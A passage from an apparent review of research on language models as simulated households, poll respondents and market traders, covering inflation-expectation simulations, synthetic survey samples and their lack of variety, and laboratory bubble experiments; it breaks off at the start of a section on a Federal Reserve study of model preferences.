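Lin, Sun and Yan (2025), in *Simulating Macroeconomic Expectations using LLM Agents*, tried to match real beliefs more closely by adding more information about each person. Their simulated households received a real respondent's traits and earlier expectations, along with randomly assigned posts about the economy from the social network X. Simulated experts received professional biographies and search results instead.

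In one test, 500 household agents and 137 expert agents predicted inflation and unemployment after shocks such as a $30 rise in the oil price, a task Andre and colleagues had earlier given to real people. In another, 3,000 household agents built from the 2024 Michigan Survey of Consumers predicted the spread of answers in the 2025 survey. Lin and colleagues sorted the simulated and real answers into ranges and scored how similar the two distributions were, with 1 meaning an identical shape. Most scores were around 0.8 and none fell below 0.5.

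The simulated experts also agreed with one another and with textbooks more than the simulated households did, which matches the known difference between real experts and households. But the simulated answers varied less than the real ones in all the experiments. Simulated households explained their predictions with economic mechanisms more often than real households, who gave a wider mix of reasons.

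Lin and colleagues then removed one component at a time. Removing people's earlier expectations was among the removals that worsened the match most, and a model with only the role instructions did worst. Relying on earlier expectations limits the savings, because someone has to survey people first. It also makes the 2025 result harder to judge, because repeating the 2024 answers would have scored well too if expectations had changed little. Lin and colleagues recommend using such simulations for pilot studies and as a supplement to real surveys.

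In *Generating Inflation Expectations with Large Language Models*, later published in the *Journal of Monetary Economics*, Zarifhonarvar (2025) studied how simulated households react to news. He gave seven newer models personas based on 7,580 participants in the New York Fed's Survey of Consumer Expectations. Before the simulated households received any news, their average inflation expectation for the next year ranged from 2.0 percent with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to 4.0 percent with its GPT-4o-mini. The median in the real survey was 3.6 percent in April 2025. Switching between two models from the same developer could therefore change the average simulated expectation from the 2 percent inflation target to double that.

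Zarifhonarvar then gave most of the agents a piece of economic information, such as the current mortgage rate or an inflation forecast, and measured how far they moved towards it:

new expectation = (1 − κ) × old expectation + κ × news

If someone who expects 3 percent inflation reads a forecast of 5 percent, they would raise their expectation to 3.5 percent with a κ of 0.25 and to 4.8 percent with a κ of 0.9. Earlier research estimated κ at between 0.10 and 0.40 for professional forecasters, while Zarifhonarvar's estimates for three of the models ranged from 0.56 to 0.98. The models also responded more to inflation forecasts than to interest rates, whereas people in an earlier experiment responded more to mortgage rates.

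Zarifhonarvar proposes that central banks test announcements on simulated households before publishing them. His estimates imply that lowering a published inflation forecast by half a point would cut short-run expectations by 0.41 to 0.50 points. Real households often miss or ignore such announcements, so a bank that relied on this estimate would greatly overestimate their effect. Zarifhonarvar warns that simulations may overstate the effects of communication.

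### Newer models and the next surge

Newer models follow instructions better, but their training data also covers the 2022 inflation surge. Anesti and colleagues asked a range of OpenAI models about current inflation without including any price rises in the prompt. Average perceived inflation was about 3 percentage points higher for each later year of release. The increase appeared even among models with the same stated training cut-off of September 2021. The economists suspect that later training on human feedback introduced newer information, so a published cut-off date does not guarantee that a test is free of it.

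They also tried six freely downloadable models with suitable training cut-offs, the largest with 30 billion parameters. All six struggled. Some gave several answers at once or invented options, and one replied that "risen by 13-14%" was probably a typo. Most of the models that could answer the survey properly had training cut-offs that were too late.

Settings do not carry over reliably either. GPT-3.5 fit best at a temperature of 1.5, but when Zarifhonarvar used that temperature with GPT-4o, the average inflation forecast was 122 percent. The Bank's multiple-choice format caps answers at 15.5 percent, while Zarifhonarvar asked for a number, so the same randomness could distort the average much more.

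The accuracy of the simulated average in February 2023 may have depended on which prices were rising, so the same model and settings could do worse in a different surge. The simulated respondents gave too much weight to food, which partly offset the too-small weight they gave to everything else. If only food and restaurant prices had risen, by 5 percent, overall inflation would have been about 0.9 percent. The slopes that Anesti and colleagues estimated imply that perceived inflation would have risen by about 1.6 points among real people and 3.4 points among simulated respondents, with no opposite error to offset the excess.

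Studies of forecasting show the risk of relying on results from a single period. *Artificial Intelligence and Inflation Forecasts* (2024) found that Google's PaLM model beat professional forecasters in most years from 2019 to 2023, a period its training data covered. In *ChatMacro* (2026), Alam, Boyle and colleagues instead collected ChatGPT's forecasts of US inflation in real time. These were largely inaccurate and out of date, although its forecasts for past periods, made under instructions to ignore later information, had looked as good as those from standard methods. Forecasting inflation is a different task from imitating households, but the same problem can affect studies of expectations and benchmarks that include household beliefs, such as *HouseholdBench* (2026). Anesti and colleagues recommend repeating the validation whenever the model or the setting changes, which means running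 the real survey again.

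## Pew's test of synthetic survey samples

The Bank of England economists checked simulated answers to one survey on one subject. In September 2026 the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, examined more broadly whether AI-generated data can duplicate the results of high-quality opinion polls. Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, answer "not really".

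Pew tested *digital twins*, synthetic respondents that each copy one real person. The prompt contains detailed information about that person, and the model answers new questions on their behalf. The comparison covered topical questions, factual knowledge and how certain the respondents sounded. Pew also examined how the results changed with the choice of model.

The twins estimated the public mood poorly and were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* reports that synthetic respondents also tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. Pew has described a similar pattern in the wider research, including its own, with AI estimates stereotyping groups and understating how much the public disagrees.

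Other tests show that the errors can be uneven. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports four studies, the last an attempt to build the strongest synthetic poll the company could. The synthetic samples could reproduce the overall partisan pattern of opinion on a few prominent political questions, but they still failed systematically on almost everything else and in breakdowns by subgroup. A model's training data includes a great deal about the prominent questions, and a respondent's party is often enough to predict the answer. The data will contain much less about a proposed change to housing benefit, and party is a weaker guide to opinion on it.

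Verasight sells surveys of real people, and Pew's work depends on them, so neither is a disinterested judge. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, also reasonably asks which sample is right when the two differ, since online panels of real people have faults too. Elections offer a way to check, because officials count the votes. In Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, synthetic data missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points across 14 races, while polling averages from the same day missed it by 6.4. (Both figures are root mean squares, which give large misses extra weight.) The human polls were not very accurate either, and 14 races are too few to measure the gap reliably.

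### How groups can differ too much while people differ too little

Exaggerated group differences suggest too much variation, and near-universal answers suggest too little. Both can hold because the variation in a survey answer Y has two parts:

Var(Y) = Σ w(g) × s²(g) + Σ w(g) × (m(g) − m)²

Here w(g) is group g's share of the population, m(g) is its average answer, s²(g) is the variance of answers within the group, and m is the average for everyone. The first sum is the variation within groups and the second is the variation between them. *Homogeneity*, meaning less variation among simulated people than among the real people they stand for, usually starts with too little variation within groups. Recht describes the result as matching the averages for each category of person but showing no diversity within each category.

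A single distortion can produce both of Pew's findings. Suppose a model starts with the right percentages for two groups of equal size but overstates the more common answer in each. The table shows the result of raising the odds of a "yes" to the fourth power, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.25.

| | Divisive question, real | Divisive question, simulated | Popular measure, real | Popular measure, simulated |
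|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" in group A | 60% | 84% | 80% | 99.6% |
| "Yes" in group B | 40% | 16% | 70% | 97% |
| Variance within groups | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.185 | 0.018 |
| Variance between groups | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.0025 | 0.0002 |

On the divisive question, the gap between the groups grows from 20 points to 67. The national average stays at 50 percent and the total variance stays at 0.25, so a researcher who checked only those two figures would find nothing wrong. On the popular measure, the same distortion makes the answers nearly unanimous and shrinks the gap from 10 points to 3.

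Real models surely make other errors too, but the evidence fits the idea that the direction of the error depends on the question. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada, on topics from health to crime. The models understated group differences on some topics and exaggerated them on others, and they rarely matched the surveys on which groups differed most. On some questions they erased differences in access to services while exaggerating differences by education, sex and race.

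Ratto also found that the models' answers for each group were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer. The divisive question shows how this can happen. The average of 50 percent is 10 points off for each group, and the simulated answers are about 24 points off. The errors were larger for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Many economic policies are aimed at these groups.

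The Bank of England economists had found something similar. The traits in their personas explained far more of the variation in simulated expectations than in real ones.

### Measuring the missing variety

Averages and total variance can hide flaws in a synthetic sample, so researchers also need to check groups and individual answers. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) distinguishes distributional validity, which concerns the centre, spread and shape of the answers, from substantive validity, which concerns relationships such as differences between groups. A sample can have one without the other. Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* directly compares the shares of people and synthetic respondents who gave each answer to each question, which would reveal an answer that synthetic respondents rarely choose.

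Correlations supply much of the favourable evidence for synthetic samples, but they are less suited to testing them. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) cites the best-known result, a 2023 study in which Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of real participants in a US election survey and obtained correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 with the human data. But a high correlation between group averages shows only that a model puts the groups in the right order with roughly the right relative spacing. If a simulation doubled every real gap between groups, the correlation would still be 1. Voting is also an easy case, because most people's choice follows from their party. *AI-generated survey data*, a set of research notes on these studies, records that the method failed for independents.

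### Why the answers cluster

Part of the explanation is that all the simulated people come from one model. Real respondents answer from different personal histories, while repeated replies for the same persona are all drawn from one set of probabilities. If the model is wrong about retired farmers, the same error affects every reply it generates for them.

Thin personas make this worse. Take two 45-year-old renters in Ohio who each earn $40,000. One has a car that is about to fail, and the other has just paid off a loan. They would use a tax rebate quite differently, but a persona listing age, housing, region and income describes them identically. If the model gives its best guess for each description X, the variance of the simulated answers is

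Var(E[Y | X]) ≤ Var(Y)

The variation among people who share a description disappears, even if every guess is as good as possible. A researcher can restore some of it by adding details to the prompts. But NIM's *Your Next Respondent Might Be an LLM* points out that this variety is only what the researcher chose to add, and that it leaves out the unforeseen effects a sample of real people would reveal.

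The third likely cause is training. After a model has learned to predict text, its developer usually trains it further on human ratings of its replies. Raters pick the best of several answers, which teaches the model to produce one good answer reliably. A survey researcher needs a model that gives unpopular answers as often as the public does. According to the summary in *AI-generated survey data*, Santurkar and colleagues found in 2023 that this kind of training made models' opinions less representative of the public, and that every human subgroup they examined was more representative than any of the models. The table above assumes the same distortion, a shift in probability towards the favoured answer.

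Raising the temperature counteracts this last cause but also adds randomness, as the Bank economists found when some of their simulated respondents reported falling prices.

### Samples that agree with themselves

An early worry was that synthetic surveys would give different results each time. For *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT answer as a range of personas and compared the results with a US election survey. According to *AI-generated survey data*, the synthetic results were not reproducible, and 48 percent of the estimated relationships between traits and opinions were wrong, some in the opposite direction to the real ones.

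Researchers have since made considerable progress on the first of these problems. In *Re-fielding Replicability of Silicon Sample-based Marketing Research*, Jahn, Klinke and colleagues (2026) ran the same survey about plant-based meat in three weekly waves. They recruited three samples of real people and generated 21 synthetic datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini, for a total of 11,648 observations on 123 variables. They checked how consistent each kind of sample's results were from one wave to the next.

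| Method of producing the sample | Average consistency |
|---|---|
| One prompt for a whole batch of respondents | 0.59 |
| Respondents generated one after another | 0.75 |
| Varied personas first, then expanded into a sample | 0.86 |
| Real people | 0.87 |

The best method was practically as repeatable as a human survey. But average alignment with the human answers stayed below 0.50 in nearly all the synthetic conditions, and the better methods improved alignment much less than repeatability. Demographics and broad preferences were fairly stable across waves. Relationships between variables and views of particular products, which are the results researchers usually want, were less stable.

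Repeatability and accuracy come apart because a survey estimate has two sources of error. For a yes/no question with true share p, a sample of n respondents and a shared error b,

expected squared error ≈ b² + p(1 − p) / n

Repeating the survey reveals only the second term. Suppose b is 8 percentage points and the public is evenly split. A sample of 1,000 synthetic respondents would typically miss by 8.2 points, and a sample of 100,000 by 8.0. A random sample of 100 real people, which has no shared error, would typically miss by 5. Synthetic respondents cost little, so it is tempting to generate more of them. The result then looks very precise because each new sample agrees with the last.

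*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) also compares language models with a much simpler technique, a Gaussian copula. This is a statistical model that generates artificial respondents by imitating how people's answers are distributed and correlated. It scored 0.82 on a combined measure, while the best language model scored 0.70. The comparison isn't quite even, because a copula has to learn from people's actual answers, and language models are usually attractive because they don't need any. Still, a ministry that already has a survey and wants more artificial respondents like the real ones may not need a language model.

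### The cost to a spending forecast

Homogeneity would matter little if governments cared only about typical people. In economic policy a minority often accounts for most of the response. Suppose 20 percent of households spend 90 percent of any extra income, and the rest spend 5 percent. The average marginal propensity to consume is

0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22

The median household spends 5 percent of the payment. If every simulated household behaves like the median one, the simulated average is also 5 percent. A government that relied on the simulation would expect a $10 billion payout to add $0.5 billion of spending, but it would actually add $2.2 billion. If the government wanted $2.2 billion of extra spending to fight a recession, it would pay out $44 billion when $10 billion would be enough.

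This is worse than the representative household in a conventional model, because an economist can at least set that household's marginal propensity to consume to the average of 0.22. A thousand simulated households could all behave identically, even though they look more realistic than a single one.

Exaggerated group differences cause a different mistake that is harder to catch. Suppose a fifth of households have low incomes, and 60 percent of them are high spenders, compared with 10 percent of other households. High spenders still make up 20 percent of the population. If the model gives every household its group's most common answer, all low-income households spend 90 percent and all others spend 5 percent.

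| | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Low-income households | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| Other households | 0.135 | 0.05 |
| All households | 0.22 | 0.22 |

The simulation's national average is exactly right, so it would pass a check against that figure. But if the government sent $1,000 to each low-income household, the simulation would forecast $900 of spending per household, while actual spending would be $560.

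The amounts are invented, and a real model's errors would be less regular. Similar reasoning applies to markets, where simulated traders who are alike have less of the disagreement that makes people trade.

### Richer profiles, mixed models and pilot studies

The most common reply to these findings is that the simulated people need better descriptions. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) explains that digital twins are meant to use rich information about individuals, which might fix both the lack of variety and the inaccuracy of earlier synthetic data. Start-ups, polling companies and large corporations have taken up the idea, but the paper identifies five distortions in the twins. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, likewise reports on a study in which twins did not replicate the views of the people they copied.

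The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Park and colleagues, who in 2024 interviewed 1,052 people and built an agent from each interview. The agents' normalised accuracy on a long-running US social survey was 0.85. The measure allows for the fact that people do not answer consistently themselves:

normalised accuracy = agent's agreement with the person / person's agreement with their own earlier answers

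If people repeat 80 percent of their answers when asked again, an agent that matches 68 percent of their answers scores 0.85. That is a good result for predicting individuals, but it is a weaker measure of variety, because accuracy rewards typical answers. If 80 percent of people agree with a statement, 1,000 agents that all agree with it will be right 80 percent of the time, despite showing no variation. According to *AI-generated survey data*, the interviews brought no advantage in economic games, the part of the study closest to economic behaviour.

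Interviews are also expensive. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) builds twins from the kinds of survey and customer records organisations already hold, which would suit a statistics office with a long-running household panel. But better construction may not be enough, since the strongest synthetic poll Verasight could build still failed on most subjects.

Mixing several models should help if their mistakes differ, and Ratto found that they often do, with models sometimes misrepresenting the same group in different ways on the same question. Averaging would cancel some of those errors, but not the ones the models share, such as the lower accuracy for disadvantaged groups. Mixing also widens the spread of answers, but the extra spread comes from differences between AI products. Two OpenAI models put average expected inflation at 2 and 4 percent, so pooling them would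 have created disagreement unrelated to households. Training a model on records of human decisions, so that it learns how much people vary, addresses the problem more directly.

Prompt wording is a further obstacle for any of these remedies. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, tested 18 models on policy questions from a large US election survey and found that results were severely sensitive to how they phrased the prompt. They also found weaknesses in subgroup analysis, which advocates often present as a strength of synthetic respondents because real surveys reach so few people in small groups.

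In *Artificial intelligence and the future of public opinion research*, published in *Nature*, Hillygus, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) treat the replacement of human respondents as a genuine risk, but argue for a measured response because survey research has adapted to new technology many times before. They base this argument on history, present no new data, and do not specify which uses are safe.

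One possible use of synthetic samples is preparatory work. In *Using large language models to generate silicon samples*, Sarstedt (2024) finds that results vary considerably across subjects and sees the most promise in the early stages of research. A finance ministry planning a survey on how households used a rebate could have synthetic respondents check the draft for confusing questions. An error at that stage does little harm, provided real people answer the final version. But researchers also use pilots to decide which answers to offer, and the homogeneity of synthetic responses is a problem for that purpose. If one household in twenty used the rebate to pay back a relative and no synthetic respondent mentions it, the option may be left off the questionnaire.

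## Asset markets with language models as traders

Unlike survey answers, traders' decisions affect one another through the market price, so small differences between simulated and real people can grow from one period to the next. Economists have run laboratory markets for decades, so researchers have plenty of human results to compare with simulations.

In 1988 Vernon Smith and two co-authors reported that people trading a share of known value still pushed its price far above that value before it crashed. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) ran a version of this experiment with people and with language models.

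### A share worth 14

Each trader starts with 100 units of cash and four shares, and trades for 30 periods. At the end of every period, each share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1, with equal probability, and cash earns 5 percent interest. After period 30, the experimenters buy back every share for 14, regardless of its last market price. In each period, traders submit the prices at which they would buy or sell, and the software picks the single price at which the most shares change hands.

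The *fundamental value* of a share is what it is worth to someone who plans to keep it. The average dividend is 0.7, so a share held through period 30 brings in 0.7 + 14 = 14.7 on average. Cash of 14 grows to 14 × 1.05 = 14.7 over the same period, so a share is worth 14 at the start of period 30. The same sum then applies to period 29, and so on back to period 1. Leaving aside any dislike of risk, the value V satisfies

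V = (0.7 + V) / 1.05, which gives V = 0.7 / 0.05 = 14

Everyone's instructions stated the dividends, the interest rate and the buyback price. Even so, in 19 markets with 342 people, the price averaged 31.3 and reached 102.

A bubble can form even when traders know a share's value, because a buyer can also profit by reselling. Someone who pays 31 for a share earns an average dividend of about 2.3 percent, less than half the interest on cash. The purchase earns less than cash would unless the price rises by almost 3 percent by the next period. If the price has been rising faster than that, buying looks sensible, and the extra demand pushes the price up again. Even a trader who has worked out the value may buy, expecting to sell to someone who has not.

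### Twenty copies of one model

Henning and colleagues ran three markets for each of six models, with 20 copies of the model trading in each market. They measured mispricing as the average of (price − 14)² over the periods. The third column shows the square root of that average, which is a typical distance from 14. The last column compares the shape of the price path with the average human one.

| Traders | Mean squared distance | Typical distance | Correlation with human prices |
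|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.1 | 1.8 | −0.40 |
| Mistral Large | 5.7 | 2.4 | −0.11 |
| Grok-2 | 17.3 | 4.2 | 0.56 |
| GPT-3.5 | 26.4 | 5.1 | 0.49 |
| People, average price | 429.8 | 20.7 | |

Grok-2 produced a small bubble and a crash. GPT-3.5's price rose steadily and never crashed, which was rare in the human markets. Gemini's price fell well below 14 and then recovered, which happened in none of the human markets. The squared distance given for GPT-3.5 is doubtful, because the paper's appendix lists an average price of 16.5 with a standard deviation of 0.9, which implies a value of about 7. Both values are much smaller than 430.

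Copies of the same model also traded alike. Among GPT-4o traders, the variance of final portfolio values was 22.8, a standard deviation of less than 5, compared with a starting portfolio value of 156. Some of this similarity comes from using the same model for every trader, as in the synthetic surveys that Pew tested. Henning and colleagues therefore ran three mixed markets, with four copies of each of the six models. Prices stayed near 14 in two of them. The third formed a clear bubble, which peaked lower than the average bubble in human markets but had the same burst of trading near the end.

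People and models had slightly different tasks. People had 20 seconds to place their orders and chose between lotteries after each round, while the models had no such time limit and could leave notes for themselves. Haste may explain some of the human mispricing. Henning and colleagues conclude that language models should not replace people in experimental finance, even in pilot studies.

### A rerun that produced bubbles

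*Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) used nearly the same market, shortened to 20 periods, with 14 models. Its prompt called each trader "rational, profit-maximizing" and stated that the share was worth 14. That should have made bubbles less likely, but the mean squared distance was 18.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 0.5 in the Caltech study, and 27.6 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.8. The two set-ups differ in several details, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

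Scores also differed widely between models from the same developer. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B scored 113.8, and its successor, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 0.05. DeepSeek V3 priced the share almost perfectly. The rerun did not support the finding that a particular model trades rationally. It did support the finding that models misprice less than people, since even the largest bubbles were much smaller than the human ones at Caltech.

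Like human investors, the traders in this study were more likely to sell after a gain than after a loss, and they forecast that recent price rises would continue. But they acted on their forecasts much more consistently than real investors, who often forecast a rise and leave their portfolios unchanged. Ouyang and Sui suggest that this is because a model's stated forecast becomes part of the text from which it generates its order, and so directly influences the order.

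### Forecasting a price that depends on the forecasts

Another family of experiments removes the trading and keeps only the expectations. Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a task that Heemeijer and colleagues had given to people in 2009. Six forecasters predict a price for 50 periods, and their average forecast F determines the price that follows. There are two versions:

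positive feedback: price = (20/21) × (F + 3) + noise

negative feedback: price = (20/21) × (123 − F) + noise

The first market resembles a share or housing market, where people who expect higher prices buy, which raises prices. The second resembles a farm market, where growers who expect high prices plant more, which lowers prices. In both, a shared forecast of 60 turns out to be correct. If everyone forecasts 70, the price comes out near 69.5 in the first market, so the forecast seems right, but near 50.5 in the second.

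People follow trends in markets with positive feedback but not in markets with negative feedback. Under positive feedback, the average person added about two-thirds of the latest price change to their forecast. GPT-4 came close to that figure and GPT-3.5 exceeded it, and neither clearly followed trends under negative feedback. This is a success, because the models adapted to the type of market, which a fixed rule would not do. But their strategies varied less than people's, and GPT-4's prices settled down only if the prompt included its reasoning from at least three earlier periods.

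At the turning point of the bubble that GPT-3.5 produced, one forecaster wrote that the upward trend would continue but forecast a price 2.5 lower than it had before. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the high temperature setting. By that account, a random draw stopped the boom, and the other forecasters then lowered their forecasts as the price fell.

Three members of that group later ran a more volatile version with newer models. In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) compared 15 models with six human markets from 2008. In those markets, the fundamental value was again 60, but forecasts could go as high as 1,000. The paper defines a bubble as a price that stays above 300 for at least three periods.

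| | People | Qwen3-14B | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markets with a bubble | 83% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Average price above 60 | 240% | 325% | 1% | 0% |
| Periods from start to peak | 15.6 | 6.6 | | |
| Periods for the price to halve after the peak | 3.2 | 8.6 | | |

Overall, Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized model from Alibaba, came closest to human behavior. It also came closer than the standard economic assumption that everyone forecasts correctly. But its bubbles grew more than twice as fast as human ones and took much longer to deflate. Gemini 3 Flash forecast exactly 60 in every period.

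Saxena and colleagues then put six different models in one market and ran it 50 times. Only two of the six formed bubbles when trading with their own copies, yet about half of the mixed runs produced one, sometimes after a long stable period. The stronger models had adapted to the other traders. When Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5 Mini shared a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B, it first forecast a price of 60, earned little, and switched to following the trend. Gemini 3 Flash also tried to predict the other models' forecasts, which raised its earnings and made the bubbles sharper.

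### Games, and a market where people do better

Markets are only one setting in which the right decision depends on what others do. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, reviews 15 studies of models in strategic games, most of which compare them with people. The models were generally fairer, more cooperative or closer to the theoretical solution, though they did worse in games that require players to coordinate. Teo explains the pattern with two equations:

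human decision = textbook decision + δ

model decision = textbook decision

Here δ is the systematic error people make because they cannot do the full calculation. Teo argues that a model skips the calculation because it can retrieve the solutions to famous games from its training text.

This fits the Caltech markets better than it fits some of Teo's own evidence. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so the textbook advice is not to cooperate. In one of the reviewed comparisons, people cooperated 37 percent of the time and GPT-3.5 did so 65 percent of the time, so the model was further from the textbook than people were. Teo allows the textbook decision to come from whichever theory is standard for each game, which makes the claim hard to refute. Manning and Horton's personas predicted human play in unfamiliar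 games, which also counts against the idea that models can produce only the textbook part.

Models can also reason less deeply than people. Discover Magazine's *How AI Systems Fail the Human Test* describes a study in which Yuan Gao and colleagues had models play the shekel game that Manning and Horton used. Many models chose 19 or 20, which takes at most one step of reasoning, while people commonly chose 17. The models' answers also changed with the language of the prompt.

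The clearest case of language models failing to match textbook predictions comes from 2026 models in one of the simplest markets economists study. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) used language models to repeat Smith's 1962 experiment with 11 buyers and 11 sellers. Each buyer has a private maximum price and each seller a private minimum, spaced from $0.75 to $3.25. Theory predicts six trades at $2.00, though no trader knows that. Smith's human traders reached this outcome within a few rounds. The table shows the fifth and last round, with the models' results averaged over ten runs.

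| Traders | Spread of prices around $2.00 | Trades | Share of possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (1962) | 3.5% | 6 | |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.7% | 6.2 | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 3.5 | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28.1% | 4.1 | 72% |

GPT-5.4's traders improved their offers one cent at a time and tended not to accept anyone else's, so many profitable trades never happened. In this case, the human traders behaved more as textbook theory predicts than the models did. A researcher therefore cannot correct a simulation by assuming that real people will always be less rational than the simulated ones.

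### Why models often give the textbook answer

One likely cause is the training text, which includes finance textbooks and, as Ouyang and Sui acknowledge, accounts of the 1988 experiment. Dividing an expected dividend by an interest rate is a standard exercise, and the prompt supplies both numbers. Developers also train models on problems with a known right answer, which rewards correct reasoning. A model trained this way and told to maximise its earnings will tend to do this calculation.

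A language model may not reproduce the human result of an experiment even when it can recall that result. When Saxena and colleagues asked their models to identify the experiment from its instructions, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash identified both the experiment and its result, which was that people had formed bubbles. Both models still forecast a price at or near 60. The instructions asked them to predict well and earn money, and neither goal requires imitating the participants from 2008.

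A bubble is also less likely when all the traders are copies of one model. If all 20 value a share at 14, none can expect to resell it at 20, so each has good reason not to pay more than 14. The adaptation of Gemini 3 Flash suggests that single-model markets are calm partly because the model trades only with copies of itself. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, also cites Federal Reserve experiments in which models relied mostly on their own information and followed the crowd less than people did, which makes a trader less likely to join a bubble.

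### Whether stronger models behave more like people

The models in the Caltech study are now old, and later results are mixed. In the forecasting markets, Saxena and colleagues found that bubbles need a model capable enough to extrapolate a trend but not so capable that it works out the fundamental value. When they switched off Qwen3-14B's step-by-step reasoning, its bubbles disappeared. OpenAI's o3 was an exception, a strong reasoning model that formed a bubble every time. But with the newest models in that study, prices were at or near the textbook price, further from human results than with some weaker models.

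*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that prices in a simulated market tracked fundamental value more closely as the share of traders run by Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite increased. But the traders they replaced bought and sold at random, so the result provides little evidence of how the models compare with people.

The broadest evidence on size comes from Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*. They tested 85 small models that differed in size and in the computing power used to train them, and measured how well each predicted people's choices in a large collection of psychology experiments. Prediction error L fell steadily with computing power C:

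log L ≈ α + β × log C, with β below zero

The line explained 97 percent of the variation between models. In one learning task, Ziems and colleagues estimate that raising accuracy from 72 to 90 percent would take about 40 times as much computing power.

However, the researchers do not expect scale alone to help with at least a third of the behavioural tasks. These include choices that reveal risk aversion, which matters for any simulation of saving or investment. The researchers also fine-tuned models of up to 8 billion parameters on human choices. Of five tasks where performance had improved least with scale, larger models did significantly better than smaller ones on only one. Part of the difficulty may be that people's attitudes to risk can change from one session to the next, so no model could predict them well.

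Ziems and colleagues used models trained only to predict text, because further training narrows the variety of answers. They caution that their results may not apply to the reasoning models that companies now sell. They also showed the model a person's earlier choices and scored its prediction of the next one, whereas models in the market studies were told to make money. A stronger model could predict people more accurately when asked to, yet behave less like them when told to maximise profit. If so, simulations might work better if the model were asked what a typical participant would do, but these market studies did not test that instruction.

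### Testing a rule against bubbles

Suppose a financial regulator is considering a tax on share purchases to discourage bubbles, and tests it on 20 copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the Caltech market. Without the tax, the price already stays within about a unit of 14, so the tax can barely bring it closer. Because there is no bubble to reduce, the estimated benefit is near zero, and the only visible effect may be a drawback, such as fewer trades. The regulator would drop the tax even if it would have halved a bubble among human traders.

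To test a policy rule, a simulation needs a model whose bubbles resemble human ones in timing and cause. If a regulator needs ten periods to notice a boom and respond, it would act before the average human bubble peaks, which takes almost 16 periods. Qwen3-14B's bubbles peak after about seven, so the same rule would look useless. If a boom ends because of a random draw, as GPT-3.5's did, the simulation can't be used to evaluate a policy meant to work through investors' confidence.

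Researchers can change the size of a bubble by changing the prompt. In Ouyang and Sui's experiments, instructions to chase price trends raised what appears to be the average price from 17.0 to 22.3, and instructions to discount trends lowered it to 15.4. A researcher could tune the prompt until the bubble matched one produced by human traders. But the researcher would then have chosen the behaviour that the policy is supposed to change, which is the reason economists already distrust hand-written agents.

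Mixed markets form bubbles without such tuning, but unpredictably, so researchers can learn little from a few runs. If half the runs produce a bubble and a rule would reduce that to 30 percent, a researcher needs about 90 runs with the rule and 90 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Simulations are cheap enough to run that many times, but the Caltech study had only three mixed runs.

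These experiments are better evidence about markets in which language models trade. Ouyang and Sui propose that regulators require commercial trading models to use prompts that discourage trend-chasing, and the experiments simulate the kind of trader this rule would cover. Ouyang and Sui add that many real trading systems rely on other kinds of training, whose effects a prompt may not change.

Textbook behaviour can also be useful when the policy question concerns incentives. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) examines markets where people bet on distant events and forgo interest on their money while they wait. If rational traders stay away for that reason and return when the market pays interest, the experiment separates the effect of the incentive from human error. Researchers would first have to check that the model trades rationally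 in the market they have built. In Struski and colleagues' market, traders run by GPT-5.4 still left a third of the possible gains unclaimed after four rounds of practice.

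## A Federal Reserve study of what language models prefer

The traders in these market experiments had one goal, to make money, but a simulated household has to weigh spending now against spending later, and its own income against other people's. If the prompt doesn't settle those trade-offs, the model's choices depend on tendencies it acquired in training. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) tried to measure those tendencies in ten freely downloadable models, most of them small. Two of the four authors work at the US Federal Reserve Board and one at the Kansas City Fed, which published an earlier version in November 2025. The paper gives their own views, not the Fed's.

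Cook and colleagues stress that a language model does not want anything. They borrow *revealed preference*, the economists' method of inferring what people value from what they choose. For example, a worker who refuses a job at $20 an hour and takes the next one at $22 reveals something about how they value waiting for a better offer, regardless of what they might say in a survey.

### Dividing a pot of money

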